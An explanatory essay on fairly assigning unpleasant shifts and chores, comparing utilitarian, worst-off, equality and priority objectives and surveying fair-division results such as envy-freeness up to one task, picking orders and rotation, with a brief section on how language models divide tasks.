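Workers who know how a program uses the numbers they report have a reason to misreport them. For example, the worst-off rule chooses the assignment in which the most burdened person carries as little as possible. If everyone reports truthfully, Ana gets the night and weekend shifts (2 + 3 = 5), Cara gets clean-up (5) and Ben gets nothing, because every other assignment would leave someone with more than 5.

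Now suppose Cara reports 20 for clean-up. The program's best option is then to give Ana night and clean-up (2 + 4 = 6), Ben the weekend (6) and Cara nothing. Cara's burden falls from 5 to 0, while the total for all three rises from 10 to 12. Reporting 7 would have had the same effect, and an employer could hardly tell a false 7 from an honest one.

A points budget stops Cara from inflating all her ratings, but she can still gain by moving points between tasks. If she spreads her 100 points as 33, 33 and 34 instead of 43, 33 and 24, the assignment with the smallest total gives Ana the night shift, Ben the other two tasks and Cara nothing.

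A fixed workload protects better against dishonest reports. The Michigan physicists can influence which shifts they get, but the target determines how many. They can still rule out a slot by marking it as unavailable, which they did for 26% of their entries. If most of a department dishonestly blocked Friday afternoons, the honest physicists would get those shifts. Assigning each task a weight avoids this problem once everyone has accepted the weights. Pay bids, in which people name a price for a shift, reintroduce the problem.

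There is little evidence on how often workers exaggerate. Rosen and colleagues didn't test for it, and the workers in Lee and colleagues' study had nothing to gain by exaggerating, because nobody used their answers to draw up a roster.

### People who have learned to expect little

Some people understate how unpleasant a task is to them. One worker told Lee and colleagues about a boss who kept giving a coworker the 5 a.m. shift despite the coworker's objections. Someone treated this way may eventually stop objecting, and might enter a low number if a program asked. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to a person's limited options "adaptive preferences". A scheduler that minimises total burden would give such a person more bad shifts because she is used to them. Lee and colleagues also suggest that many shift workers have never had the chance to form preferences, because employers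 ask them only about their availability.

Scaling helps if Ana has become resigned to unpleasant work in general, because it removes the overall level of her numbers. But if she has become resigned to nights in particular, nights would still get the smallest share of her 100 points. Her employer could give her a few months without nights and then ask her again. If her score for nights rose from 2 to 6, she would still get all three shifts under the original points, but under the scaled points Ben would get the night shift and she would get the weekend shift.

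## The smallest total burden, the worst-off worker, or equal burdens

Even with perfectly accurate numbers for Ana, Ben and Cara, the employer would still have to choose an objective before deciding who should work which shift. Let b(i) be person i's burden, the sum of c(i, j) · x(i, j) over all tasks, with c now measured in points instead of wages. The table shows the solution to the example under three objectives, using the original points and assuming they are comparable between people.

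| Objective | Quantity to minimise | Roster | Burdens of Ana, Ben, Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | Σ b(i) | Ana does all three shifts | 9, 0, 0 | 9 |
| Worst-off rule | max b(i) | Ana night and weekend, Cara clean-up | 5, 0, 5 | 10 |
| Smallest gap | max b(i) − min b(i) | Ana night, Ben weekend, Cara clean-up | 2, 6, 5 | 13 |
| Smallest gap (tied) | max b(i) − min b(i) | Ana clean-up, Ben night, Cara weekend | 4, 8, 7 | 19 |

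Minimizing the total burden means giving each shift to whoever minds it least, which is always Ana. Minimizing the burden on the worst-off worker means giving Ben no shifts, because even his mildest would add 6 points to his burden. Making burdens as equal as possible leaves a gap of 4 points between the most and least burdened people. Two rosters achieve this, but everyone's burden is 2 points higher in one than in the other.

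### The case for the smallest total

Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on everyone's welfare, so they would choose the roster with 9 points. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) argues that a rational person who didn't know whose place they would take would choose by the expected result. Someone equally likely to be Ana, Ben or Cara would expect 3 points if Ana did everything and 3.3 under the worst-off rule. Harsanyi also describes a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Treating the worse-off patient would do much less good, and Harsanyi thinks the utilitarian choice, treating the otherwise healthy patient, is also the common-sense one.

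The problem with the 9-point roster is that Ana gets every shift, every week, so in a year she would carry 468 points and her colleagues none. It's little comfort to her that someone who didn't know which worker they would be would have accepted the roster. A utilitarian can reply that the program does count Ana's points, and that moving the weekend shift to Ben would spare her 3 points but give him 6. A better reply is that the numbers are incomplete. If tiredness added 2 points to Ana's third shift in a week, the total for her doing every shift would be 11, and the roster with the smallest total would be the one that the worst-off rule selects.

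One part of Harsanyi's defence works less well for shifts than for medicine. Rawls objected that sacrificing one person's interests to a larger sum treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answers that "merely as a means" naturally refers to using someone's body or faculties to serve others without proper concern for their interests, whereas the cancer patient only goes without a drug. But a scheduler that gives Ana all the shifts does use her body and time to serve others, so Harsanyi would have to argue that counting her points in full shows proper concern for her interests.

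### The worst-off worker

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, would judge its institutions by how the worst-off person fares. Harsanyi objects that nobody sensible makes decisions by looking only at the worst that could happen. A New Yorker who did would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one at home because the plane might crash. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls had already given reasons for favouring the worst-off that don't depend on any rule for choosing under uncertainty, so the plane example doesn't count against them. Harsanyi's other objection still does: favouring the worst-off could mean giving a scarce antibiotic to a terminally ill patient with pneumonia rather than to an otherwise healthy one.

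It also still has the worst-off rule give absolute priority to the worst-off worker, which is hard to accept in a large workforce. Suppose one roster gives 6 points to one person and 1 point to each of 99 others, for a total of 105, while another gives 5 points to each of the 100 people, for a total of 500. The worst-off rule selects the second roster, adding 4 points to each of 99 people to spare one person 1 point.

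The worst-off rule also has a smaller defect, which is easy to repair. It depends only on the largest burden, so it ranks burdens of 20, 15, 10 and 5 equally with 20, 10, 10 and 10, an example from *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (Matl, Hartl and Vidal, 2016). The lexicographic version, which Rawls also favoured for such cases, breaks the tie by minimising the second-largest burden, then the third, and so on. An employer who adopts the worst-off rule should use this version, but it makes no difference in the case of the 100 workers.

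Employers can't simply cite Rawls to justify the rule either. His principles concern the basic structure of society, and scholars disagree about whether private companies are part of it, according to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*. The rule also uses "worst-off" differently than Rawls does. A surgeon on a terrible night shift may be the most burdened person in the hospital and still have the best life overall of anyone there.

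*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people choose differently when they don't yet know their own position. In its studies, 2,508 people played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four, and each decided whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. In four of the five studies, people who chose before learning their position were more likely to have the assistant help the disadvantaged. In one study, 66% of those who had made this choice kept it after moving to a position where it no longer helped them, compared with 29% of those who had chosen the larger harvest and then moved to a position where that hurt them.

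The veil had no significant effect in the remaining study, which labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the wording may explain part of the result. The players were also handing out help, not chores, and could choose only between two extremes. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people supported a mixture, guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximizing the total.

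### Many small burdens against one large one

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects aiming for the smallest total burden for a different reason. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes an example from his book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment in a television station has fallen on Jones, who is receiving extremely painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's.

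Suppose that everyone in a hospital has a burden of 5 points, and that giving one porter most of the worst jobs would let 400 colleagues leave a few minutes early. Each colleague's burden would fall to 4.9, and the porter's would rise to 35. Minimizing the total burden favors this schedule, since the colleagues save 40 points between them and the porter gains only 30. A scheduler for a large workforce can easily face such a choice, because the more people it schedules, the more often small savings will add up to enough to outweigh one person's large burden.

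Bertram doubts that most people would share Scanlon's view about the match. A more serious problem is that comparing complaints one at a time would also mean sparing one person 10 points by giving a thousand others 9 points each. Some of Scanlon's followers therefore let burdens add up if they are close enough in size to the largest one. This seems right for the porter, whose 30 extra points are a much larger burden than a few minutes at the end of a shift, but somebody still has to decide how close in size the burdens must be.

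### Equal burdens and levelling down

A program that minimises inequality can do so by making people worse off, although equality is an attractive aim for a team. Of the two rosters with a gap of 4 points, one has burdens of 2, 6 and 5, and the other has burdens of 4, 8 and 7. Everyone is worse off in the second, but the standard deviation is the same for both, and the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, is lower for the second. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between people divided by the average burden, so it falls when everyone's burden rises by the same amount. It is 0.21 for the first roster and 0.14 for the second, the lowest value of all 27 rosters.

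The same thing happens in route planning. Matl and colleagues found the exact best trade-offs between cost and equality for 60 small delivery problems. When they measured inequality by the gap, the standard deviation or a similar statistic, 86% to 89% of the resulting plans could be replaced by a cheaper one in which every route was as short or shorter. In one problem, a plan had a smaller gap between its longest and shortest routes than another plan (2.11 instead of 3.27), but all five of its routes were at least 6 units longer. This never happened when they minimised the longest route instead. The problem can't arise if the total is fixed, as it is when an employer counts shifts, so a formula that was harmless for shift counts may become harmful once the employer switches to personal burden.

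The aim of equal burdens faces what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have burdens of 2, 6 and 5, and their employer invents a pointless form that adds 3 points to Ana's burden. The gap between the largest and smallest burdens shrinks from 4 points to 1, but nobody benefits. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) argues that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must regard this as an improvement in one respect. They can still say it is worse overall, because they also value things other than equality. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better, and that a loss which helps no one doesn't make an outcome better in any respect.

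The best answer comes from Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, which argues that the objection relies on the more general idea that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. If that were true, it would not be bad at all for cruel people to have better lives than kind ones, as long as nobody was harmed by the difference. Temkin rejects the idea and holds that inequality is unfair when the people who are worse off neither deserved nor chose to be.

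An employer doesn't need to settle this dispute. As Parfit explains, people can also object to inequality because of how somebody produced it, and when something is easy to divide, unequal shares can look like favouritism. On this view the employer has no reason to invent the form, but does owe Ana and Cara an explanation of why Ben has the week off. Equality is therefore a sensible default, which the employer can depart from when there is a reason, but a poor quantity for a program to optimise.

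### Giving larger burdens more weight

Parfit's alternative to equality is the priority view, on which "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He compares being worse off to being at high altitude, where people find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. On this view, relief for a heavily burdened worker matters more because her burden is heavy, not because her colleagues' burdens are lighter. There is therefore no reason to favor the pointless form.

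One way to build this into a program is to minimise the sum of squares, Σ b(i)². Raising someone's burden from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the sum, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds 17. If Ana does everything, the sum is 81. With burdens of 2, 6 and 5 it is 65, and with 5, 0 and 5 it is 50, the lowest possible, so minimising it gives the same roster as the worst-off rule. In the workforce of 100, the sum is 135 with one person at 6 and the rest at 1, and 2,500 with everyone at 5. Here, unlike the worst-off rule, it favours the first roster, which is much more sensible.

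The exponent controls how much priority the most burdened get. An exponent of 1 gives the smallest total, and very large exponents approach the worst-off rule. For Ana, Ben and Cara, any exponent above about 1.18 is enough to take clean-up away from Ana, because reassigning it raises the total by only one point. Economists use a similar scale for benefits, called alpha fairness, which runs from the plain total at zero to the worst-off rule at infinity (*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, 2021).

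Squaring doesn't fully answer Scanlon. The porter's extra work adds 1,200 to the sum of squares, and each colleague who leaves early takes off 0.99. The program therefore wouldn't assign the porter the extra work to let 400 colleagues leave early, but it would for 1,300. A constraint that nobody may carry more than, say, 20 points would protect the porter in a hospital of any size. Another option is to minimise the total until inequality becomes too large and then switch to the worst-off rule. If the employer allowed a gap of at most 8 points, the roster that gives Ana everything would trigger the switch. *Operational Research* (2023) notes that such a threshold may be easier to interpret than alpha, and a manager would certainly find 8 points easier to explain to the staff than an exponent of 1.18.

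The priority view has problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Ana faces either a certain burden of 6 or a coin toss between 0 and 10, and nobody else is affected. The toss averages 5, so she would choose it if she wanted the lower expected burden. The sum of squares is 36 for the certain burden and averages 50 for the toss, so the program would overrule her even though this benefits no one. *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord, 2015) describes a case in which the priority view increases inequality, lowers total well-being and makes everyone's prospects worse.

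*In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that even if the priority view neglects the unity of a single person's life, this doesn't straightforwardly count against it as a view about dividing things between people. A scheduler could apply this distinction by giving more weight to the burdens of worse-off workers when dividing tasks between colleagues, but letting each person make trade-offs within their own share.

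### Whether minding a task less is a reason to get more of it

Ana minds every shift less than her colleagues do, but the difference varies by shift. Giving her the night shift creates at least 6 fewer points of burden than giving it to anyone else. The difference is 3 points for the weekend and 1 for clean-up. Her tolerance is a strong reason to give her the night shift, but a very weak reason to add clean-up when she already has two shifts. Ignoring her tolerance altogether would mean giving Ben or Cara a miserable night to spare Ana a mildly unpleasant one.

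The reason is also weaker if Ana's low numbers reflect resignation, or if Ben's high ones are exaggerated. Even if the numbers are accurate, the worst-off rule assigns Ben none of the unpleasant work because he dislikes all of it so much. Ana and Cara might well envy him, with good reason if he does the same job for the same pay.

Other facts about people could change the answer. Standard measures of equality treat workers as interchangeable, and Matl and colleagues note that this isn't appropriate when people have different needs or rights. One solution is to set each person their own target. Suppose Ana has a half-time contract, so the program counts each of her points double. The worst-off rule then gives her only the night shift, while Ben gets the weekend and Cara gets clean-up. An earlier bargain can also matter. If Ben had a real choice and accepted lower pay for a contract without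 nights, sparing him nights keeps a promise.

Needs often belong in the constraints. Cara's bad shoulder should rule out heavy lifting, even if she gives it few points. Ability is a more doubtful reason to restrict who does a task. Whoever does it has to be competent, but people are often good at unpleasant work because they have always had to do it. The same five employees will keep scrubbing the fish counter under every objective in this section if the supermarket never gives anyone else hygiene training.

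### Language models without a stated objective

If an employer asked a language model for a fair roster without settling these questions, the result would depend on the model's default tendencies. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign maths and research questions to 12 weaker models, treating each task as an opportunity instead of a burden. The models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 for equality (one minus the Gini coefficient), well below the 0.82 for random assignment. Shi and colleagues call this a utilitarian tendency, but the models were not especially efficient either. The most productive one achieved only 57% of the output per unit of cost of a simple rule that favours the best performers.

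Newer models don't necessarily match human judgement better. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and models whether they would accept particular shares of a pirate treasure. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the main comparison, gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

How a request is framed can also affect which division a model favors. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that people dividing goods often chose the most equal division, while four older models rarely proposed it unless it had some other advantage. Yet two of those models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently chose it when it was on a list of options. An employer who asks a model to draw up a roster might therefore get a different kind of roster than one who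 asks it to choose among finished ones.

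## Fair shares and envy when tasks cannot be split

The smallest total, the worst-off rule and the smallest gap all require Ana's points to be comparable with Ben's. Much of the mathematics of fair division does not need this, because its tests use only each person's own points to compare their list of tasks with other lists. Tripling all of Ana's numbers would therefore not change which rosters pass.

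### Fair share and envy

A person's *fair share* is the burden that all the tasks would place on them, divided by the number of workers. Ana's points for the three shifts add up to 9, so her fair share is 3. Ben's and Cara's points each add up to 21, so each has a fair share of 7. An assignment is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have a colleague's tasks than their own.

Giving Ana the night shift, Ben the weekend and Cara the clean-up passes both tests. Their burdens of 2, 6 and 5 are within their fair shares, and each of them has the shift they mind least, so nobody wants to trade. The roster is also Pareto efficient, because the only way to make one of them better off is to give that person no shift, and then a colleague has to work two.

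Envy-freeness is a stricter test than fair shares, and Aziz, Caragiannis and colleagues (2018) give a short proof in *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores*. If Ben finds his own list no worse than either of the others, then three times his burden is at most his total for all three lists, so he has at most a third of that total. But if Ben worked the clean-up shift and Cara the weekend, each would have exactly 7 points, their fair share, and would still envy the other.

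The smallest-total roster fails both tests, since Ana carries 9 points against a fair share of 3. The worst-off rule's roster also fails both, since Ana has nights and weekends, which is 5 points, and envies both colleagues. The worst-off rule gives Ana more work because her numbers are low, while fair share depends only on how she rates the shifts relative to each other. An employer who trusts the points may find the envy-free roster wasteful, since its total is 13 instead of 10, but one who doesn't trust them has a good reason to prefer it, because it stays envy-free whatever scale each person was using.

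### Envy up to one task

Some envy may be unavoidable when tasks cannot be split. If two people have one fish counter to scrub, whoever gets the job envies the other and does twice their fair share.

The usual remedy, which Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, dates to work from 2004 and 2011, is to tolerate envy that a single task accounts for. An assignment is *envy-free up to one task* if, whenever Ben envies Cara, taking some one task off his own list would end his envy. Write L(i) for person i's list and c(i, L) for the points that i gives to a list L. Then for every person i who envies a colleague j, there must be a task t in L(i) such that

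c(i, L(i) − t) ≤ c(i, L(j)).

With three people and three shifts, a roster passes this test only if each person has one shift. If someone has none, someone else has at least two and would still envy the idle colleague after losing one. So the smallest-total and worst-off rosters fail again. All six rosters with one shift each pass, including the one with burdens of 4, 8 and 7, in which Ana and Ben would both gain from a trade. Of the six, only the envy-free roster is Pareto efficient.

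The condition allows more envy when tasks are larger, because an extra fifteen minutes of scrubbing and an extra twelve-hour night both count as one task. An employer can therefore strengthen the guarantee by dividing large unpleasant tasks before assigning them. The employer can also use payments. According to *Fair Division with Indivisible Goods, Chores, and Cake* (2025), there is always an assignment that meets the condition and that suitable payments would make envy-free.

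### Taking turns to pick

If people take turns in a fixed order, each taking the remaining task they mind least, the resulting assignment is always envy-free up to one task. Suppose the employer has five shifts to fill (one night, two weekend and two clean-up), and Ana, Ben and Cara choose in that order.

1. Ana takes the night shift (2 points).
2. Ben takes a weekend (6).
3. Cara takes a clean-up (5).
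4. Ana takes the other weekend (3).
5. Ben gets the other clean-up (7).

Ben now has 13 points and envies Cara, whose single clean-up shift would be 7 points for him. Without his last pick, he would have 6 points and would no longer envy her. Ana has 5 points and also envies Cara, because a clean-up shift would be 4 points for her. Without her second shift, she would have 2 points, and her envy would end too.

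Aziz and colleagues argue roughly as follows that this always works. They leave out Ben's last pick and compare the rest of his list with Ana's. Ben made his first pick before Ana made her second, his second before her third, and so on. Each time, he could have taken the task she later took, and he chose one he minded no more than that. Cara picks after Ben, so they compare his first pick with her first, his second with her second, and so on. In both cases, Ben's remaining tasks are no worse for him than his colleague's full list.

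Picking also demands little of workers. Feige and Huang (2022), in *On picking sequences for chores*, point out that people only have to name a task when their turn comes, without rating the tasks numerically, and can see how they ended up with their list. They also designed picking orders that limit how burdensome anyone's list can be. Suppose Ben divided the tasks into lists, one per worker, as evenly as he could, and then got the worst list. With a suitable picking order, if he always picks the task he minds least, his burden will be at most 1.6 times as heavy as that list.

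The procedure can be wasteful, though. Suppose Ana shares four tasks with a new colleague, Dan, who loathes cleaning up.

| | Night | Weekend | Clean-up | Locking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Dan | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

Ana takes the night, Dan locks up, Ana takes the weekend, and Dan has to clean up. She has 5 points and he has 11. If Ana did only the clean-up and Dan did everything else, she would have 4 points and he would have 5, and neither would envy the other.

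Taking turns can also fail when people like some of the tasks. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, two people agree that one task gives 2 points of pleasure and three others carry 3 points of burden each. Whoever goes first gets the pleasant task and one bad one, and the other person gets two bad ones. Even with one bad task removed, the second person has 3 points of burden, while the first has a net burden of 1. The solution is to hand out the unwanted tasks first and then let people pick the pleasant ones in reverse order. This matters for rosters because a few nurses prefer nights.

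### Why chores are harder than goods

Researchers call unwanted tasks "chores" and things people want "goods". Several methods that work for goods fail for chores, so chores can't simply be treated as goods with negative value.

One such method is trading in a circle. If Ana envies Ben, Ben envies Cara and Cara envies Ana, they can pass their lists round so that all three are happier. This never breaks the "up to one" guarantee for goods, but it can for chores, according to the survey *Mixed Fair Division* (2023). Suppose Ana rates her only task at 10 points of burden, each of Ben's nine tasks at 1, and Cara's only task at 1. Ana passes the test, because removing her one task leaves her with nothing to do. If she takes Ben's list in a trade, her burden falls to 9, but removing one task now leaves 8, far more than Cara's 1. Trades are safe if everyone involved gets the list they like best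 out of everyone's, because they then envy nobody.

Goods can also be divided both fairly and efficiently by maximising the product of everyone's benefits. Minimising the product of burdens doesn't do the same for chores, because the product is zero, its lowest possible value, whenever somebody has no tasks, as in 21 of the 27 rosters for Ana, Ben and Cara.

Even if tasks could be split, a fair division could be hard to compute. For divisible items, an imaginary market in which everyone has the same income has an equilibrium that is both envy-free and Pareto efficient. Fast methods find this equilibrium for goods when a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. For chores, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) proved in *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* that finding it exactly is as hard as the hardest problems in the class CLS, for which nobody knows a fast method.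 Good approximations are still feasible to compute.

### What always exists and what software can find quickly

The table covers equal workers whose burdens add up. A method counts as quick if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

| Condition | Does such an assignment always exist? | Is there a quick method? |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | No | |
| Envy-free up to one task | Yes | Yes, taking turns |
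| Envy-free up to one task and Pareto efficient | Yes | Only for a fixed number of people |
| Envy-free up to any task | Not with four or more people | In special cases |
| Envy-free up to any task, within a factor of 2 | Yes | For a factor just above 3 |

*Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) settled a long-standing question about combining fairness with efficiency. It starts by giving each person a positive weight w(i) and minimising the weighted total, Σ w(i) · b(i). The outcome is always Pareto efficient, because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would make the weighted total smaller. Equal weights give Ana all three shifts, but if Ben and Cara have a weight of 1, any weight for Ana between 2 and 4 gives the envy-free roster.

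Mahara proved that suitable weights exist for every set of additive burdens, and that one of the assignments they lead to is envy-free up to one task. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, so it does not show how to find the weights. A fast method exists for any fixed number of people, but a method that is practical for five people may be far too slow for fifty. An employer whose software already minimises total burden could try different weights and check each resulting roster for envy, since each check takes a computer almost no time.

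The stricter condition is *envy-free up to any task*, meaning that removing any one of the envious person's tasks, even the smallest, must end the envy. Suppose Ben works a night shift, which he rates at 8 points, and locks the front door, which he rates at 1. Cara only locks the back door, which Ben would also rate at 1. Removing the night shift ends Ben's envy, so this unfair roster is envy-free up to one task. But removing the front door instead leaves him with 8 points against Cara's 1, so the roster fails the stricter test.

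He and Tao (2026) proved in *EFX for Additive Chores* that some sets of tasks admit no such assignment. In their example, four people share 13 tasks. Three large tasks each count as 20 points of unpleasantness for everyone. Five small tasks each count as 1 point for two of the people and 7 for the other two, and the remaining five are the other way round. He and Tao show that three different people must take the large tasks, and that the fourth person's tasks must total at least 20 points by everyone's count, so she needs at least three small tasks of each kind. She then has at least 24 points by her own count, and at least 23 without her easiest task. At most two of the tasks she counts as 7 are left for her three colleagues, so at least one colleague has none of them. That colleague has a large task and at most two 1-point tasks, for a total of 22 or less, so she envies that person.

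An EFX assignment always exists when there are at most twice as many tasks as people, and software can find it quickly. *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores* (Zhang, 2026) shows that one also exists for three people with up to eight tasks, using programs to confirm that at least one assignment works however burdensome each person finds each task. A ward with 20 nurses and 100 shifts is far outside both cases.

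For larger problems there are only approximations. *Existence of 2-EFX Allocations of Chores* (Garg and Murhekar, 2025) proved that there is always an assignment in which each person's list, after removing any one task, has at most twice the burden of any colleague's list. In November 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (Murhekar, 2026) and *Polynomial-Time Approximate EFX for Chores via Flow and Matching* (Qin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) independently gave quick methods for finding assignments with a factor just above 3. Qin and colleagues also constructed a case with four people and ten tasks in which no assignment achieves a factor below 1.1. The factor of 3 is a mathematical achievement, but it would do little to reassure a worker. He and Tao found cases where every assignment that meets the strict condition is Pareto inefficient. An employer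 could reasonably use the strict condition to choose between good rosters, but shouldn't promise to meet it.

### Part-time staff

If Ana works half-time and her colleagues work full-time, her share of the work is 1/5 and theirs is 2/5 each. Her fair share drops to 1.8 points, and Ben's and Cara's rise to 8.4 each. No roster keeps everyone within these limits. Even the night shift alone puts Ana over her limit, at 2 points. If she works no shifts, Ben or Cara has to work two, which is at least 12 points.

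The "up to one task" test still works when people have different shares, if each list's burden is divided by the share of the person who has it. Mahara proved that there is always a Pareto-efficient assignment that passes this weighted test. In this example, it could again be Ana on nights, Ben on the weekend and Cara on clean-up. Part-time and full-time staff can also take turns picking tasks, with full-time staff picking more often. Feige and Huang designed picking orders for any set of shares. Under these orders, nobody who picks honestly carries more than 1.733 times a benchmark similar to fair share.

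Stricter tests can backfire when shares are unequal. *On the Incompatibility of Weighted PROPX and Pareto Optimality for Indivisible Chores* (Aziz and Li, 2026) studies the requirement that each person's workload be within their fair share once any one of their tasks is removed. In its example, one person has 30% of the responsibility and the other has 70%.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Fair share |
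|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-timer (30%) | 12 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Full-timer (70%) | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 16.8 |

The only assignment that passes gives A to the part-timer, for 12 points, and the rest to the full-timer, for 13. Both would be better off if the part-timer did B and D, for 11 points, and the full-timer did A and C, for 12. But that second assignment fails because, without task B, the part-timer would still have 10 points, a tenth of a point too many. Two people with equal shares never face this conflict, but three or more can face it even when their shares are almost equal. *Revisiting EFX and fPO Allocations for Binary Chores* (2026) gives a case with two people, four tasks and shares of 4/9 and 5/9 in which no assignment is envy-free up to any task. For a workforce with mixed contracts, the weaker test combined with Pareto efficiency is the better choice.

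### What the theory leaves out

Most of these results assume that burdens add up, but many burdens don't. *Fair Distribution of Delivery Orders* (Hosseini, Narang and Wąs, 2023) describes two couriers with seven orders, several of them along the same road. An efficient division gives one courier a route of length 3 and the other a route of length 5. It fails the "up to one" test because dropping the farthest order only shortens the longer route to 4, which is still longer than the other courier's. A division that passes has routes of 5 and 6 because it sends both couriers down the same road, and both would be better off trading two of their orders. In this example, no division is both fair in this sense and efficient. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar, 2026) shows a similar conflict with two people and six tasks. Envy-freeness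 up to one task is still always possible on its own, so when burdens interact, an employer may have to give up efficiency to achieve it.

The theory also assumes that anyone can do any task. If Ben lacks hygiene training and an employer enters 1,000 points for clean-up to keep him off it, his fair share rises from 7 to 338, and he could then work every night and weekend without exceeding it. Skills should be entered as constraints instead, though constraints may rule out the fair assignment that a theorem guarantees.

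Legal limits, such as a maximum number of nights per week, cause the same problem. *Efficient Nearly-Fair Division with Capacity Constraints* (2022) explains that a standard method for dividing goods under such caps fails for chores because it relies on trading in circles. Mahara cites a result that covers caps for any number of people, n, but it guarantees only that moving up to n(n − 1) tasks would end a person's envy. For 20 people that is 380 tasks, so the result guarantees nothing for a roster of 100 shifts.

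The guarantees hold only if people are honest. Feige and Huang note that someone who picks only once can do no better than take the task they mind least, and that this is also the safest strategy for someone who picks several times and fears the worst from colleagues. But a person who picks more than once and knows what colleagues dislike can do better by picking dishonestly. Suppose Cara is on leave and Ana picks first and third. If Ana is honest, she takes the night shift, Ben takes the weekend, and she gets the clean-up, for a total of 6 points. If she takes the weekend first, Ben takes the clean-up because he hates nights, which leaves her the night shift. Her burden falls to 5 and Ben's rises from 6 to 7. If the order never changes, she can do this every week.

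## Taking turns, and when sharing a hazard makes it worse

An employer can change who picks first so that Ana doesn't benefit every week. People can also take turns doing the unpleasant work, so a roster that treats someone badly this week may be part of a schedule that is fair over three months.

### Rotation

Under full rotation, Ana, Ben and Cara each work the night, weekend and clean-up shifts once in every three-week cycle. At the end of each cycle they have all done the same work, so nobody has reason to envy a colleague. The employer doesn't need to know anyone's points, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues (2023) note in *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* that this works for any set of tasks if the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people. If the rotation stops partway through a cycle, whoever has done a particularly bad task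 most often may have done more than their fair share.

Rotation increases the total burden when people's dislikes differ. Over three weeks of rotation, Ana bears 9 points of burden, Ben 21 and Cara 21, for a total of 51. If each of them kept the shift they mind least, the total would be 39. Rotation therefore makes the total burden 31% higher and leaves all three worse off.

A longer schedule can be both fair and efficient where a short one can't. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have two jobs to cover each week. Emptying the bins is a burden of 1 point for each of them, while clearing a drain is 1 point for Ana but 3 for Ben and Cara. With numbers like these, Igarashi and colleagues show that the only envy-free schedule over three weeks gives everyone each job once. That schedule is inefficient, because if Ben swapped his turn at the drain for Ana's turn at the bins, his burden would fall from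 4 to 2 and hers would stay at 2. But Cara, still on 4, would then envy him.

Over six weeks, Ana can clear the drain four times and never empty the bins, while Ben and Cara each clear the drain once and empty the bins three times. Ana has 4 points, the same as under full rotation, and Ben and Cara have 6 each instead of 8. Nobody envies anyone, and the schedule is Pareto efficient. Igarashi and colleagues prove that such a schedule always exists if the employer can choose the number of rounds.

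People also care about what happens before the cycle ends. If six people rotate daily through six tasks ranked from easiest to hardest, the person who starts with the second-hardest gets the hardest the next day. Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, look for orders in which everyone gets a task from the easier half within two days, one from the easiest third within three days, and so on. They found orders that meet their full set of conditions for up to 11 people, and proved that none exists for 12 or for any number above 108. The method assumes that everyone ranks the tasks the same way. If they don't, an employer can instead let people choose tasks in turn and rotate who chooses first.

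It's harder to stay fair when different tasks keep arriving and nobody can hand back work they have already done. Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Temporal Fair Division for Chores*, asks whether an assignment can be envy-free up to one task after every arrival if the employer knows all the tasks in advance. This is always possible for two people, but it depends on the early choices. Suppose one person rates the unpleasantness of three tasks at 3, 1 and 3 points, and the other rates it at 1, 3 and 3. If each of them does the early task they mind more, giving the third task to either person breaks the condition.

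Teh constructs cases with three people and only nine tasks in which every assignment fails envy-freeness up to one task at some point. Loosening the test by any fixed factor still leaves cases where every assignment fails. An employer can promise that assignments will meet the test at the end of each quarter, but not on every day in between.

### Keeping a running account

Guards at Netherlands Railways (NS), the country's largest passenger railway, already rotate their work. Van Rossum (2025) explains in *Optimising Fair Work Allocation* that they belong to groups at 28 bases, and that the members of a group cycle through the same roster. Since a wave of strikes in 2001, NS has also had rules for sharing "sweet" and "sour" work between bases. But two groups at the same base can have very different rosters, and NS builds the rosters from a yearly timetable that changes with maintenance and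 events.

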